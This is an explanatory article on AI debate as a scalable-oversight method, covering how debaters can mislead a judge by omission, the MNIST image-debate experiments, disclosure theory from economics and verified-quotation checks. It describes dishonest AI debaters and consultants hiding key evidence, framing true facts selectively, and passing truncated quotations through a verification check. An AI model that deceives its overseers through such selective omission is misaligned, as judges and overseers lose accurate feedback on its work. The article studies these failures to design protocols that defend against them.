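# Protocol rules that make omission costly in AI debate

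## How a debater can mislead by leaving things out

AI debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback on AI work that the overseer, whether a person or another model, knows too little to evaluate unaided. Two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the winning model gets the reward. The method relies on each model having a reason to point out what is wrong with the other's case. Flaws are harder to point out when every sentence in the case is true and the fault lies in what is missing. Several procedural rules, some with precedents in law and competitive debating, are meant to penalize such omissions.

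### Debate, the judge and the consultant

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the debate game in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent wins, the other loses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a version of this game with a weaker model as the judge. They sampled the judge's vote eight times per debate. If six votes went to the model defending a solution, it received a reward of 0.75 and its critic received 0.25.

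Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither debater says anything false, but each reply adds a fact that the previous speaker left out and that could reverse the decision.

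The judge depends on such replies because it usually cannot see all the evidence. Some questions involve too much material to show to a person, so the debaters reveal small parts of it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) created the same gap deliberately. Their debaters read a short story, while the judge saw only the arguments and the brief quotations that the debaters chose to reveal, so everything the judge learned about the story came from someone who was trying to win.

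Researchers measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer and no opponent replies. Michael and colleagues had their consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time and let the judge ask questions. They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to earn high ratings. Raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones will teach a model to sound right. The comparison is somewhat unfair to consultancy, since a real model may be right more than half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that consultancy has drawn criticism as a benchmark.

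Omission can mislead a judge when no opponent is there to object. In 52% of the consultancies that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge could not extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Adding an opponent seems to help, at least for human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no improvement. Their results for weaker AI judges were mixed. These accuracy figures do not measure how much of the human gain came from opponents filling in what the other side had left out.

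### An invented example: the hospital file

In this invented case, a hospital must decide whether to adopt an AI triage tool now or wait a year. The tool ranks emergency department patients by urgency. One debater argues for adopting now and the other for waiting. Both work from the same file of ten findings, which the judge, a member of the hospital's board, has not read.

| Findings that favour adopting now | Findings that favour waiting |
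|---|---|
| Two hospitals that use the tool cut average waits by 18 minutes | A trial at a similar hospital went badly: the tool ranked 9 of 60 patients with sepsis as non-urgent, where nurses made that mistake with 3 |
| On past records the tool agreed with senior nurses in 91% of cases | The supplier will release a retrained version in ten months |
| The department is six triage nurses short | The tool cannot read laboratory results until the hospital upgrades its records system |
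| The supplier's discount ends this year | The tool is less accurate for patients over 80 |
| Most nurses who tried the tool want to keep it | The regulator plans to publish guidance next year |

Each debater has 450 words, the total allowed over three speeches in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). If it takes about 100 words to present a finding with its quotation and a sentence on why it matters, each debater can present about four findings, with about 50 words left for everything else, including any answer to the opponent.

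So each debater leaves out at least six findings, however honest it is, and even if two debaters choose entirely different findings, two go unmentioned. A debater who picked four findings at random would miss the trial 60% of the time. Leaving the trial out of a speech is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, and a rule that punished every omission would punish every debater, including honest ones.

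Removing the length limit would create another problem. When Kenton and colleagues let their critic write at any length, its speeches grew longer and it won on almost every question, because the judge favoured long answers. Caps of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but sometimes prevented the critic from saying enough.

### Omission, falsehood and materiality

Suppose the debater for adopting now writes that no hospital has had trouble with the tool. The opponent can show that this is false by pointing to the sentence and then to the trial. Now suppose the debater writes instead that two hospitals using the tool cut their waits by 18 minutes. This is accurate, so checking it against the file would turn up no error, but the judge may still believe that hospitals do well with the tool. To correct that impression, someone has to produce the trial.

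Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This claim doesn't fit omission well, because refuting a lie means attacking a statement, and an omission leaves no statement to attack. Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and suggested instructing the judge to punish misleading behaviour once the other player has revealed it. That instruction only helps if the other player reveals the omission.

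Debaters can still mislead by omission under a strict honesty rule. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that agents restricted to correct claims may still choose which ones to present and how to frame them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built selective presentation into the debate format in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Their debaters argued over who was guilty in a detective story, and each opened with preselected true facts that favoured its own side. The judge therefore began with two accurate accounts of the same case with different emphases.

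A useful rule must therefore target material omission, which means leaving out something the debater has that would noticeably change the judge's view. Let *J(T)* be the probability that the judge gives to the debater's answer after reading the transcript *T*, and let *J(T + e)* be the probability after the same judge also reads item *e*. Omitting *e* is material when the two probabilities differ by at least some threshold *d*. Suppose the board member ends the debate 70% in favour of adopting now, and that the sepsis trial would bring that down to 45% while the nurses' survey would raise it to 71%. With a threshold of ten points, omitting the trial is material and omitting the survey is trivial.

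American securities law needed a similar line, because a company that asks its shareholders for their votes cannot tell them everything either. A lower court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. In 1976 the Supreme Court rejected that test in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has also asked whether the omitted fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to a reasonable investor. The difference between "might" and "would" matters for debate because nearly all ten findings in the hospital file might interest a board member, and a debater with room for four could never satisfy the looser test.

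The "total mix" wording also implies that whether an item is material depends on what else is in the transcript. If the judge has already read that the tool is less accurate for patients over 80 and that it cannot see laboratory results, news of the trial will change the judge's opinion less. Two findings that are each trivial can also be material together.

The definition also doesn't depend on intention. A debater who overlooks a decisive finding commits a material omission, just as one who hides it does, even if the finding would have helped its own side. The definition is deliberately this broad because the judge goes wrong in the same way in both cases, though there may be reason to penalize the careless debater less.

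### Why questions of strategy and value are harder

In most debate experiments, researchers know the right answer, so they can work out afterwards which omission misled the judge. Michael and colleagues could compare a failed debate with the story and tag the missing evidence. Researchers usually know the right answer even when the subject is contested. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, where a judge can be right or wrong.

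The hospital has no such answer key. If it adopts the tool, it will never see what would have happened that year if it had waited. A bad result might also follow a sound decision, so nobody can mark the board member's verdict as an error and trace it to a missing finding.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran into this limit in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, where they held debates on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. These questions had no correct answers, so the researchers could not compute judge accuracy and instead measured how often each debater won. Win rate measures persuasion, so a debater who successfully hides the sepsis trial will have a high one.

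Better records would not fully settle which omissions are material, because materiality depends partly on how the judge weighs outcomes. A board member who cares most about missed emergencies might fall from 70% to 45% on hearing of the trial, while a colleague more concerned about overcrowding might fall only to 66%. The omission is material for the first judge and trivial for the second, even though both have the same file, hear the same speeches and understand them correctly. A debater who does not know the judge's priorities therefore cannot be sure which findings it must disclose. Michael and colleagues similarly observe that when a question is ambiguous in real use, the answer may depend on the judge's values and goals, which the debaters must know, infer or ask about. They also warn that a debater could persuade the judge to adopt a framing that works against the judge's interests.

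Combining the evidence is also a problem. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the considerations and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when some simple operation can combine the considerations, but are unsure whether it works in general. There is no obvious simple way to combine shorter waits with missed sepsis.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how a developer might use debate training to argue that a research system is safe, but they exclude questions that involve value judgements. Kenton and colleagues list value judgements and trade-offs among the tasks where methods like debate are most needed, but their own experiments used mathematics, where they could check the answers. The best evidence for the rules on omission therefore comes from settings fairly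 different from the hospital's.

### The exposure chain

An omission is exposed when the opponent shows the judge what was left out and the judge accepts that it matters. Three things have to happen for that, and the probability of exposure, *p*, is their product:

*p = a × s × j*

Here *a* is the probability that the opponent has the missing item, *s* is the probability that an opponent that has the item brings it up, and *j* is the probability that the judge, once told, accepts that the item matters. Multiplying them does not assume that they are independent, because *s* and *j* are each conditional on the step before. The chain is this reference's own way of breaking down the problem, not a result from the literature.

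Suppose the debater arguing for adopting now leaves out the trial. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that the opponent's copy of the file contains it, a 50% chance that the opponent then uses it, and an 80% chance that the board member then grasps its importance. The probability of exposure is *p* = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the omission escapes exposure 64% of the time. In 10% of cases the opponent never had the trial, in 45% the opponent had it but didn't mention it, and in 9% the opponent mentioned it but the board member didn't grasp its importance. *p* would rise only to 0.45 if the board member always grasped the trial's importance, but to 0.72 if the opponent always used the trial when it was in the file.

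An even chance of speaking may be reasonable even though the trial is the waiting side's best evidence, because the debater has to recognise that and have about 100 words left when it does. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed, even though the debaters had the whole story in front of them and many came from a university debate team. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater did make. These shares overlap and come from roughly two dozen failed debates, so they cannot be used as estimates of 1 − *s* and 1 − *j*, but they do show that both steps fail in practice.

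The missing item can also be a flaw that somebody needs skill to find. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports tests on code and logic problems in which debate beat consultancy for three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and the judge treated the critic's speeches as claims to verify. In the other two, debate had no effect, and the judge checked far less once a critic joined. Liu and colleagues write that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

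The links also affect one another. An opponent who expects the judge to be unmoved has less reason to use a quarter of its findings on the trial, so a low *j* tends to lower *s*. A longer explanation may raise *j*, but it uses up words needed for the next exposure.

Each of the four rules works on a different part of this chain:

- Verified quotations, which the protocol checks word for word against the source, act on *j* by giving the judge a reason to believe the item once it appears.
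- Penalties for exposed omissions act mainly on *s*, because they pay the opponent to speak up, and the penalty needed to deter a debater depends on *p*.
- A counterargument section, in which each debater must state the strongest case against its own answer, goes around *a* and *s* by asking for the item from the side that left it out.
- A shared evidence pool acts on *a* by opening the same sources to both debaters.

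## Debates in which the only possible deception is selection: the image experiments

A debate about a picture can be designed so that the debaters can mislead the judge only by choosing what to show. The debaters see the whole picture, while the judge sees only the few points they reveal. The debaters can't lie about those points, which are genuine, and they make no speeches. In the exposure chain, both debaters hold all the evidence and *a* equals 1. Any error comes from which points the debaters show and how the judge interprets them.

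### The 2018 digit game

Irving and colleagues tried this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two agents, one assigned to be honest and the other to lie, saw an image of a digit, and each announced which digit it would argue for. They then took turns revealing one pixel of the handwriting until the judge had four pixels in one version of the game and six in another. The judge, a small neural network, scored the digits on those pixels alone, and the agent whose digit scored higher won.

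The judge was a network trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. Given random pixels, it identified the right digit 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. In debate, the honest agent won 85.2% of games with four pixels and 88.9% with six. The agents needed no training, because a search program chose their moves by trying 10,000 continuations before each one and using the judge to evaluate the outcomes.

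Much of the gain depended on making the liar commit to one wrong digit at the start. In a version without this commitment, the liar won if the judge favoured any wrong digit, so it could switch digits as pixels appeared. The honest agent's win rate then fell to 59.7% with four pixels and 74.4% with six. In the four-pixel games without commitment, the honest agent won 68.4% of the time when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first.

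Successful lies mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. An 8 has ink nearly everywhere that a 5 does, plus some more, so the honest agent's best reply would be to show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. But the rules let agents reveal only pixels with ink, and Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably explains the pattern. If so, the rule created an omission that the honest agent could see but not expose.

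These early results come from a very small system and compare debate only with random pixels. They don't show whether the opponent helped, because a single well-informed agent choosing the pixels might have done as well.

### The 2026 rerun

Researchers reran the game in 2026 with consultancy as a comparison. They published the results as a forum post without peer review, along with their code and data. They divided each picture into 36 cells and let the judge see four, which allows 58,905 selections. Besides MNIST, they used FashionMNIST, which contains images of clothing, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs. They used each collection in its original form and in a "whitened" form, altered so that a simple linear classifier could do no better than guess, for a total of six variants.

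In consultancy, the agent names a class, such as "shirt" or "7", and shows the four cells that make the judge most confident in it. In the basic form of debate, the first agent names a class and shows two cells. An opponent, which names no class, then shows the two cells that most reduce the judge's confidence in the first agent's class. A program worked through every possible sequence of moves, so both agents played perfectly. Both aimed only to influence the judge's confidence, regardless of the true class. The consultant could name whichever class it could make the judge most confident in, whereas Michael and colleagues had assigned their consultant an answer.

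The researchers distinguish two measures. *Selection accuracy* is how often the class that the first agent names is correct. *Judge accuracy* is how often the judge's own favourite class is correct after it has seen the cells. They treat selection accuracy as the main measure because it describes the answers people would get from the model. As Irving and colleagues point out, after training the agents can state their answers without debating.

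Four well-chosen cells are enough to inform the judge very well. The researchers had a strong classifier label each full picture, then gave the judge the four cells that best supported that label. On MNIST, the judge's accuracy was 99.2%, the same as the strong classifier's, compared with 60.6% when the four cells were random. On whitened CIFAR-10, the hardest variant, it was 67.4%, compared with 31.0% with random cells.

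### A judge that takes the cells for a random sample

The first judge in the rerun was trained on random cells and then stayed frozen while the agents searched for its weaknesses. It processed every set of four cells as if they had been chosen at random.

The researchers varied how hard the agents searched. At the strongest setting, an agent picked the best option available. At weaker settings, it picked at random from an increasingly long list of good options. At the weakest, it showed random cells but still had to name a class, and it named the one the judge would favour on average over all 58,905 selections. This averaging works well, as the first column of figures shows.

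| Images | Selection accuracy, random cells | Selection accuracy, perfect consultancy | Selection accuracy, perfect debate | Judge accuracy, perfect debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 88.8% |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% | 72.8% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% | 76.2% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 42.4% |
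| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 32.2% |

As the consultant went from random to perfect play, its selection accuracy fell on all six variants, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. Debate accuracy stayed roughly flat, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above its starting level. This range includes a second format in which the agents alternated one cell at a time.

The judge is confidently wrong on some of the 58,905 selections. A consultant that chooses at random seldom shows one of these, while a perfect consultant finds them whenever they serve its purpose. In debate, the first agent controls only two of the four cells, so it cannot assemble a misleading set by itself.

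The opponent seems to have done little else. With both agents at their best shared setting, debate beat the random-cell average by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six variants. The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly kept the first agent away from the rare selections that fool the judge.

The last column of the table shows why the two measures should be reported separately. On whitened MNIST, the first agent named the right class 93.0% of the time, but the judge's own reading of the cells was right only 72.8% of the time. The opponent had chosen half of those cells to undermine a claim that was usually true. Strengthening the opponent made the judge's reading less accurate, but it made the first agent's claims slightly more truthful on most variants. An experiment that reported only judge accuracy could therefore miss a benefit of debate.

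### A judge that expects selection

For the second half of the rerun, the researchers trained the judge on the cells that agents chose. At each step, the agents found their best play against the current judge, and the researchers then updated the judge using the resulting cells and the true class. To keep the computation manageable, the program searched 1,296 options per picture instead of all of them.

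Irving and colleagues deliberately kept their judge fixed. They argued that training the judge together with the agents assumes knowledge of the true answers, which debate is supposed to do without. The 2026 researchers accept that their training is unrealistic, but they train the judge anyway because the theory behind debate assumes a judge whose only weakness is limited computing power. A judge that mistakes chosen evidence for random evidence has a different weakness, and debate might look useful only because it compensates for that weakness.

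They ran the trained judges in two forms, one that saw only the cells and one that also saw which class each agent had named. These are the MNIST results when each debater shows both of its cells at once:

| Protocol | Judge accuracy, class hidden | Selection accuracy, class hidden | Judge accuracy, class shown | Selection accuracy, class shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | not reported | 94.4% | 94.4% |
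| Debate, opponent names no class | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| Debate, opponent names a class before any cells appear | 58.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Debate, opponent names a class after all cells appear | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

Debate no longer had an advantage. On whitened FashionMNIST, its best selection accuracy was 76.2%, against 75.5% for consultancy. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller search, it was 46.0% against 44.9%, and the researchers do not consider that gap statistically significant. Debates generally did worse when the agents took turns showing one cell than when each showed two at once, and the researchers found no clear explanation.

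When the judge could see the named class, it learned to accept the first agent's claim nearly every time, so judge accuracy and selection accuracy became almost identical. This strategy worked for the judge because the agent had adapted to it. Training penalized the judge for every false claim it accepted, so it learned to give low scores to false claims that the cells could reveal. The agent then named a wrong class only where four cells left the judge unable to tell. On whitened FashionMNIST, the agent still named a wrong class about a quarter of the time.

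The 58.4% figure comes from a flaw in the rules. The opponent could name the same class as the first agent, and when it did, neither agent could gain or lose anything, so neither had a reason to show informative cells. Although the agents were right 93.8% of the time, the judge did no better with the cells they showed than it would have with random ones. Having the opponent name its class only after all the cells had been shown fixed most of the problem. The same problem could arise in any debate that lets both sides give the same answer, as Irving and colleagues' original rules do.

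The researchers also trained judges that saw the same cells without knowing which agent had revealed each one. This lowered judge accuracy from 92.3% to 87.0% when the class was hidden and the opponent named no class. The difference nearly disappeared when the class was shown. Knowing who revealed a cell evidently helps the judge interpret it, although the judge may only have been using this information to work out which digit the first agent was backing.

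### Why a sceptical judge can do without an opponent

Economists have a theory of judges who expect selection. Its central result, unravelling, comes from two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and the other Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose that the supplier of the hospital's triage tool holds an audit certificate grading the tool good, fair or poor. A good tool is worth $90,000 a year to the hospital, a fair one $60,000 and a poor one $30,000, and each grade is equally likely. The hospital pays whatever it expects the tool to be worth. It knows that the supplier has a certificate, which the supplier can show or withhold but cannot forge.

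If every supplier kept quiet, the hospital would pay the average, $60,000. A supplier with a good tool can get $90,000 by showing its certificate, so it does. Silence now means that the tool is fair or poor, and the hospital pays a silent supplier $45,000. A supplier with a fair tool can get $60,000 by showing its certificate, so it does too. Only suppliers with poor tools are left, so the hospital pays a silent supplier $30,000 and nobody gains by hiding anything. The argument works for any number of grades, because the best member of a silent group is always worth more than the group's average. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) describes the same logic from the receiver's side. If the sender conceals something, the receiver assumes the worst, which makes the concealment unprofitable.

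Like a hospital that pays every silent supplier $60,000, the frozen judge does not count omission against the claim. The trained judge seems to have learned something closer to the sceptical inference. If the picture really showed a shirt, the agent could have found four cells that looked more like a shirt, so a weak selection counts against the claim. This reading fits another of the rerun's results, in which chosen cells were more informative than random ones to a judge trained on a consultant's selections. On whitened FashionMNIST, that judge reached 76.6%, while a judge of the same design that averaged over random cells reached 64.6%. On CIFAR-10, however, the gain was under one point. Unravelling also cannot be complete in this game, because an agent with four cells to show has to leave 32 hidden even if it is honest.

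The result also depends on other conditions. Ali and colleagues list obstacles from earlier research, including the cost of disclosing, doubt about whether the sender has any evidence, and naive receivers. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point to one that bears directly on debate, which is that the receiver may have only a few actions to choose from. Suppose that the hospital can only take or leave the tool at a fixed price of $55,000. If every supplier keeps quiet, the hospital expects a tool worth $60,000 and buys. Suppliers with good or fair tools then have no reason to produce their certificates, and a supplier with a poor tool sells it for $25,000 more than it is worth. The hospital could still get the truth by refusing to buy without a certificate, but it would have to adopt that policy itself, because good suppliers no longer have a reason to disclose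 unprompted.

Likewise, when a judge picks one of two answers, a debater that already expects to win has little reason to show more evidence. A reward that rises with the judge's support, like the one Kenton and colleagues used, should restore some of the incentive, because stronger evidence can then increase the reward even for a debater that would have won anyway.

### When an opponent can replace scepticism

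Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. If the decision-maker lacks either quality, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or even remove the need for both when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

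Opposed interests can protect a naive hospital. Suppose a rival supplier also has a copy of the certificate and wants the hospital to pay as little as possible for the first supplier's tool. The hospital draws no conclusions from silence and assumes $60,000 unless someone shows it the certificate. The first supplier will show it if the tool is good, and the rival will show it if the tool is poor. If the tool is fair, neither gains by showing it, but $60,000 is already correct. The hospital doesn't have to think about anyone's motives, because whenever its assumption is wrong, one of the suppliers profits from correcting it.

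Both results of the 2026 rerun fit this account. With the frozen judge, adding an opponent raised selection accuracy on whitened MNIST from 72.0% to 93.0%. With judges that had learned to account for selection, adding an opponent raised accuracy very little.

The opponent protects the hospital completely in the example because a single certificate settles the question and either side can produce it. In the image game, no single cell settles what the picture shows, and each agent can reveal only two. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) studies a related problem, in which parties with exactly opposed interests choose what tests or reports to commission before anyone knows the results. In most cases, the decision-maker learns the full truth. But when the parties can choose only from a very limited set of investigations, competition can reduce the information the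 decision-maker gets. The image game differs in its details, but a similar effect may explain why the consultancy judge was more accurate than every debate judge in the MNIST experiments with the class hidden. A consultant uses all four cells to make one case, while debaters split them between two opposing cases.

### How much people infer from silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people make the sceptical inference in a simple game between a sender and a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

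When the receiver is only partly sceptical, some senders still gain by concealing information. If the hospital assumes that a silent supplier's tool is worth $50,000, suppliers with fair tools will show their certificates, but a supplier with a poor one gains $20,000 by keeping quiet. If the hospital assumes $65,000, suppliers with fair tools will keep quiet as well. A sender who can judge how credulous the receiver is therefore knows how much to hide, and the senders in the experiment could judge this fairly well.

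The qualification about feedback matters a lot for AI debate, because the trained judges in the image game learned the true class after every practice picture, while the hospital's board member will get no such feedback. A human judge is probably more suspicious than the frozen judge but much less practised than the trained one. For experiments with language models, the 2026 researchers recommend training the judge and say that explaining the exact protocol to it can also help.

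### From four cells to open-ended argument

A judge that expects selection can correct for it without the opponent's help if it knows what an honest advocate could have shown. The trained image judge knew this because there were always 36 cells, the agents always saw all of them, and the judge had practised on many pictures of each class. Someone who reads a debate about the hospital file lacks this knowledge. She can guess that the findings the adopting side left out help it less than the four it used, and this can make her less confident, but she won't know that one of them is the sepsis trial unless someone tells her. Both sides have to leave findings out, so assuming the worst about every gap would count against both answers. She also has less reason for suspicion if she is unsure whether a debater ever had the missing item.

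Pictures are also unusual in that random evidence from them is informative. Averaging over random selections was a hard benchmark for debate to beat, but the researchers doubt it would work as well on other material. Random lines from a book would rarely answer a specific question about it, and a judge that averaged over them might reach the wrong answer. An opponent could therefore help the judge more in a debate about a document than in the image game, though the rerun did not test this.

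The largest difference is that the image agents could not explain anything. As a minimal substitute for argument, the researchers let agents attach a one-bit signal, with no agreed meaning, to each cell. The agents mostly used the signals to repeat the class they had already named, and accuracy barely changed. This result is weak evidence about the effect of speech. In the researchers' view, arguments help a judge that is short of computing power, because they spare it from working out what the evidence implies, whereas the image judge was mainly short of evidence. The honest agent in the 2018 experiments also could not point out that something was missing, such as a stroke in the supposed 8, as a debater with words could.

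Open-ended argument also loses the guarantee that what the judge sees is genuine. Irving and colleagues treat this guarantee as necessary for debate to work, since two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the image game, the protocol uncovers the cell. But a debater quoting from the report of the sepsis trial could change the wording, and a judge who had not read the report could not tell.

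## Verified quotations and citations in debates about a hidden text

A written debate can regain the image game's guarantee if the protocol checks each quotation against the source and marks those that match. The judge then knows that a marked passage is genuine without reading the source. Debaters still choose which passages to quote, so the opponent usually has to point out omissions.

### Human debaters and a story the judge cannot read

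Michael and colleagues tested this arrangement in 2023. Their 19 participants, mostly undergraduates from New York University's debate team, argued over science fiction stories that averaged 27,700 characters. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice reading comprehension questions. The researchers kept questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader with unlimited time got right. They also dropped questions that readers could answer from a sentence or two, so a single quotation would rarely settle a debate.

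Each debater defended one of two answers. Both wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then they took turns. The system highlighted quotations from the story, gave their position in the text and listed them in story order in a side panel. After each round, the judge could question the debaters, gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. A debater's score depended only on the judge's final probability for its answer. Leaving something out therefore lowered a debater's score only if it lowered that probability.

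Judges reached the right verdict in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The same check applied to consultants' quotations, so the check alone cannot explain the gap. Judges saw slightly more verified text in consultancies, with 402 characters of new quotation per round against 362 from the two debaters together, and more of the story overall. The researchers suggest that a debater's claim becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, while a consultant's claims are untrustworthy from the start and need more quotations to support them.

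### The same question with and without an opponent

One of the stories, *The Cool War*, follows a Russian spy called Pashkov, who sells small arms to two Cuban agents. The question was why he sold them. The right answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. Michael and colleagues published a debate and a consultancy on this question to illustrate the contrast between the two formats, so readers can't tell from these examples how typical either one is.

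The debater with the wrong answer quoted what Pashkov tells the Cubans: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The line is genuine and seems to answer the question. The opponent quoted a later passage in which two Cuban agents are under arrest and complain that a "fat little Russian" has framed them. The judge still put 70% on the wrong answer after these opening statements. The opponent then quoted Pashkov describing himself as short and fat, and then a passage in which he leaves an invoice in a stolen car after taking it from the Cubans. The judge ended the debate 99% sure of the right answer.

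The judge had also noticed a gap between two of the quotations about the arms sale and asked the debater defending the wrong answer to fill it in. That debater eventually quoted part of the missing text, in which Pashkov slips the Cubans' invoice into his pocket, and the passage helped the other side. The judge could ask for the exact text the debater had skipped because the system showed where in the story each quotation came from.

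In the consultancy, a single consultant argued for the wrong answer over eleven speeches and kept returning to the line about disturbances. The judge asked for whatever evidence the other side would use. The consultant quoted the arrest of the Cubans but broke off, saying there was no quotation space left. By the position numbers, the quotation ended about twenty words before the exchange in which the Cubans say they were framed. The consultant added that the arrest would be hard to turn into an argument for the other answer. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, found nothing decisive, and chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, remarking that evidence "could be being hidden here".

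Like the sceptical receivers in the economic theory, this judge was suspicious, but didn't know where in the story to look. The opposing debater had read the story and could go straight to the relevant passages.

### Two kinds of missing evidence

The 52% and 46% figures from Michael and colleagues' error analysis describe different failures. In about 13 of the 25 mistaken consultancies (52%), a dishonest consultant kept the key evidence from the judge. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, so if they argued in half of the 96 sessions, they succeeded about 19 times. On that assumption, hidden evidence played a part in about two-thirds of their successes, which makes omission a major reason consultancy failed.

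In about 11 of the 24 mistaken debates, the honest debater failed to use evidence that would have helped its own side. The dishonest debater had no reason to mention that evidence, so the omission went unexposed. Honest consultants made the same mistake in another 20% of the mistaken consultancies. Counting both kinds of omission, missing evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in roughly 19% of all consultancies and 7% of all debates. These figures are rough because the categories depend on the researchers' reading of a few dozen transcripts, but they suggest that opponents in debates exposed many omissions and missed a substantial number.

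In 25% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either debater had answered the other. In 21%, a debater failed to respond to the other side's arguments. Earlier experiments with QuALITY questions, which allowed at most one rebuttal, found no significant benefit from debate. Michael and colleagues suspect that the short format was partly responsible, but judges in those experiments could also skim the story, which may have made the debaters less useful.

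An opponent must also be good at finding passages. When GPT-4 replaced humans as debater and consultant, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so the opponent made no detectable difference. The two GPT-4 debaters together quoted only 127 characters of new text per round, about a third as much as the human pair, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations. GPT-4 was also poor at hiding things. Judges did better when the GPT-4 consultant was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%), perhaps because it lied badly. Stronger models may be better at both finding evidence and concealing it, so these 2023 results are a poor guide to current debaters.

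### How the quotation check works

Khan and colleagues built a similar check into debates between language models in 2024, also on QuALITY stories. A debater puts a passage between quotation tags, and a tool searches the story for a direct match. If the tool finds one, it changes the tags to mark the quotation as verified. Otherwise, it marks the quotation as unverified. Quotations without tags also count as unverified. The judge sees which quotations are verified and is instructed to trust only those.

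Software that matches text usually normalises it first, removing differences unrelated to wording, such as line breaks or the shape of quotation marks. Otherwise, a debater could copy a sentence faithfully and still fail the check. Too much normalisation would be worse, because a tool that ignored small words might treat "safe" and "not safe" as the same. Khan and colleagues also normalised text when they looked for fabricated quotations, counting a quotation as fake if it was more than seven words long and shared no sequence of words with the story.

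To see what a direct match can establish, suppose that the report of the sepsis trial in the hospital file contains these two sentences: "The tool ranked patients as well as the nurses did, except those with sepsis. It ranked 9 of 60 sepsis patients as non-urgent, where the nurses ranked 3." The debaters could quote or misquote it in several ways:

| Text between the quotation tags | Result of the check | Does it represent the report fairly? |
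|---|---|---|
| "ranked 9 of 60 sepsis patients as non-urgent" | Verified | Yes |
| "ranked 9 of 600 sepsis patients as non-urgent" | Unverified | No, the number is wrong |
| "missed sepsis three times as often as the nurses" | Unverified | Yes, but the words are not the report's |
| "The tool ranked patients as well as the nurses did" | Verified | No, it cuts off the exception |

The check catches the altered number, but it also rejects an accurate paraphrase and accepts a quotation that stops just before the important words. The opponent can easily correct the last problem by quoting the rest of the sentence. If the opponent overlooks the cut, the board member sees the shortened quotation marked as verified and may find it more convincing than an ordinary claim.

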